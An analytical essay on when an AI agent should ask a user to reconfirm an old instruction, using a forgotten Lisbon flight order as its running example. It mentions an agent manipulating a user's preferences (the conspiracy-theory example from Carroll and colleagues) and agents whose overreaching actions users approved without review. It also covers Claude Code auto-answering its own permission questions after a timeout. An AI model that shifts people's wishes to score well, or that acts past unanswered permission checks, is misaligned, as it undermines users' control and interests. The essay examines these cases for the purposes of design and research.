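Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The paper also reports a direct test of attention, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

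Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, and people may be more careful with their own money.

The model can allow for inattention. Let r be the chance that a user who has lost interest reads the question properly and says no. Asking then beats acting when

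p × r × (L − b) > c

If r were 13.6%, a question about the Lisbon flight would save the user €6.56 on average and cost her €2. If r were 5%, it would save her €2.41 on average, only €0.41 more than it costs. An agent that asks about everything can therefore make even its most important questions barely worth asking.

People do consider some kinds of questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often do so to improve the plan, but they have evidently looked at it. Asking someone whether she still wants to go to Lisbon is more like asking her to approve a plan than a command, because the question is about her goal and she can answer it without technical knowledge. If the agent asked once, eight months after the order, she would probably give a considered answer.

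*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent pause before making a binding commitment and ask for approval by naming the specific action and its key details, instead of asking "are you sure". That may not be enough for an old instruction. A user asked to approve an €80 flight to Lisbon on 20 November may just check the price and the date. The agent should also remind her that she gave the instruction in March and ask whether she still wants the trip.

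A general rule that old instructions need approval may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents whose users had written their own policies carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and the users had approved 133 of them when prompted. This suggests that such rules depend on the user's attention as much as other prompts do. They leave the decision for later, when the user may be busy.

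An agent should not treat a run of approvals as evidence that it can stop asking. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An agent that learned from those clicks would treat actions its user had approved without review as actions the user wanted.

### If the user does not reply

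If the user ignored LookOut's question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Doing nothing was safe because she could still make the appointment herself.

Coding agents have a harder choice, because an unanswered question can hold up hours of work. On 1 July 2026, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that answered its own questions if the user did not respond within 60 seconds. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, said on Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs, and agreed that users should have had to opt in. Some users had come to rely on the questions as a safety check, though he had not designed them as one. Anthropic soon made waiting the default again. In June, users of the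 coding tool Cursor had made a similar complaint in a forum report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, and asked for a way to make the agent wait however long the reply took.

Claude Code users can still turn on a timer that lets the agent continue if they don't answer its question. When time runs out, the agent goes ahead with whichever option was already selected (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). If a travel-booking agent worked this way and "Book it" was already selected, it would buy the ticket even if the user had left her phone in another room.

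*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that an approval request should state what happens if nobody responds, and that the agent should pause in that case. The model supports this advice for the Lisbon flight. The agent could infer almost nothing from eight months without a word about the city, because nobody had asked. Silence after a direct question is more informative. Suppose that 20% of users who still want to go and 50% of those who have lost interest would fail to answer before the fare rose. Silence then raises p, the probability that the user has lost interest, from 0.60 to 0.79, and booking changes from an expected gain of €11 to an expected loss of €32. Booking would have an expected loss even if silence were only about a quarter more common among users who have lost interest than among those who still want to go.

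The theories of well-being disagree more about what the agent should do if the user doesn't reply than about whether it should ask. If b is €60, booking after an unanswered question is worth about €15, so a prior-desire theorist could agree that the agent should ask, but tell it to book if it gets no reply. Someone who puts permission first would ask whether the agent can still reasonably believe that the user wants the flight. She hasn't withdrawn her instruction, but the agent asked because it had doubts, and her silence hasn't resolved them.

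Acting is sometimes safer than waiting for an answer. If an agent asks whether to renew the user's home insurance and she doesn't reply, it should probably renew. An unnecessary policy would cost her a premium, part of which she might recover, while a lapse could cost her far more. The agent should choose its default by comparing the two mistakes, and when it asks, it should tell her which one it will risk if she doesn't reply.

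### When the question changes the wish

The model assumes that the user either wants the trip or doesn't, and that her answer shows which. But the question can influence what she wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in psychology and economics suggesting that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two rates convey the same information. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". They also report that making a choice can lead people to value the chosen option more, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand.

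None of that research concerns forgotten instructions, but the Lisbon user's attitude to the trip is weak. A message with a photograph of the river at sunset might make her want to go, and tapping "yes" might make her keener. If the message instead said "Cancel old order?", she might tap "yes" to that too.

Her revived wish may not last until she is in Lisbon. If it fades by the next morning, she will have paid €80 for a trip she doesn't want, even though she answered truthfully. The agent could reduce this risk by giving her a day to reconsider, if the fare allows it. It could also mention the cost and make saying no as easy as saying yes. A company that earns commission on bookings would have a reason to use the sunset instead.

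An agent can't entirely avoid influencing her, since even a plain question reminds her of Lisbon. Kanwal and Tran accept this and propose limits on how an AI system may change people. One limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person, looking back with her final preferences, would not strongly prefer another readily available course. This rules out showing her a sunset photograph that leads to a purchase she regrets. But it would allow an agent to talk her into the trip if the agent also made sure she never regretted it.

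### Whose preferences should score the outcome

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem formally. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses an action at each step and receives a score for the result. The paper adds θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ can change over time, including through the agent's actions. An action that scores well by her preferences in March may therefore score badly by those she has in November.

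We have to choose which θ to use for scoring before we can say what the agent should do. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, which the table applies to the Lisbon booking.

| Objective | Whose preferences score the result | What it implies in November |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each step | Don't book, unless the agent can make her want to go |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Book if she will end up glad, even if the agent persuaded her |
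| Initial reward | Hers in March | Book |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each step without the agent | Don't book, if her interest would have faded anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, but the agent must not alter how they develop | Don't book, and don't ask if asking might change her mind |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking only one step ahead | Don't book, because the payment counts but the later trip does not |
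| Privileged reward | A single set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Don't book, because in November she would rather keep the €80 |

Real-time reward resembles concurrentism, since it scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong when an agent pursues it. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them to him scores −100 at first and +100 at each step after he is converted, so an agent that looks more than two steps ahead will convert him. Concurrentism places no conditions on how someone came to want a thing. Gary's employer didn't try to revive his love of Japan, but an agent whose developer rewarded it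 for satisfying users might learn to revive their old wishes, or to encourage wishes that are easy to satisfy.

Initial reward avoids some of this, but it can lock people into what they used to want. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a young man who longs to be a poet. In their version, becoming a poet would make him dislike the life. An agent that judged every outcome by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable. The March order carries a milder form of the same risk.

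ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits an action only if the action is no worse than doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. When those preferences conflict, inaction is often the only option left. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks rewarding influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be much use. They are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles the question.

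The analysis assumes that the AI system already knows what the person wants and how that will change. The agent with the Lisbon order does not know this, which is the main reason for it to ask. The framework is more useful as a warning about how to ask, because it treats a question as another action that can change θ.

### Keeping the old goal or following the new one

Some writers on AI alignment distinguish static alignment, in which a system keeps serving the wishes people had when they set it up, from dynamic alignment, in which it updates as their wishes change. An agent that watches holiday fares and never asks whether the user still wants to go is statically aligned. Dynamic alignment seems better for a holiday, but the agent then has to find out what the user now wants, and reading her messages for clues intrudes on her privacy. Asking her every few months keeps the agent roughly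 up to date without that intrusion.

A developer who prefers dynamic alignment must still decide which changes to follow. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether models keep up with a user's changing tastes, treats relying on an outdated preference as an error. Each change in the test has a known cause and one correct current value, but real changes are less clear-cut. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose later moral judgements took fewer features of each case into account. An AI system should follow the change if these people had worked out what mattered to them, but perhaps not if they had stopped considering everything in front of them. Similarly, a user who says "no, forget it" to the Lisbon question at the end of a long day could have lost interest for good or could just be clearing her notifications.

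*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) calls a version of this difficulty the Anchoring Problem, which arises for AI advisers that help someone decide by her own values. An adviser can "drop anchor" by holding to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever she now aspires to. Neither policy is reliable, because people's ideas of who they want to be change and are often vague or contradictory.

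The paper's answer is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser works through the question with the user, encourages her to take part in the decision, and points out where her stated values, aspirations and behaviour don't match. For the Lisbon order, the agent might say that she asked for the trip in March, that she hasn't opened the last ten digests of flats, and that a cheap fare has now come up. It could then ask whether she wants to take the trip, postpone it or close both orders. The agent could learn more this way than from a yes-or-no question, because a user whose new job has left her short of leave could keep the fare watch for the spring.

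Co-reasoning takes much more of the user's time. If a conversation takes €50 worth of her effort, it isn't worth having about the flight, where even a perfect answer is worth only €48. It makes more sense for the yearly donation to Lisbon's tiles, which could continue for decades and may reflect something she once cared about deeply. Pointing out a mismatch may also shame her into keeping a commitment she has good reason to leave. An agent that mentions her unopened digests should be equally ready to hear that she has moved on or that she has been meaning to read them.
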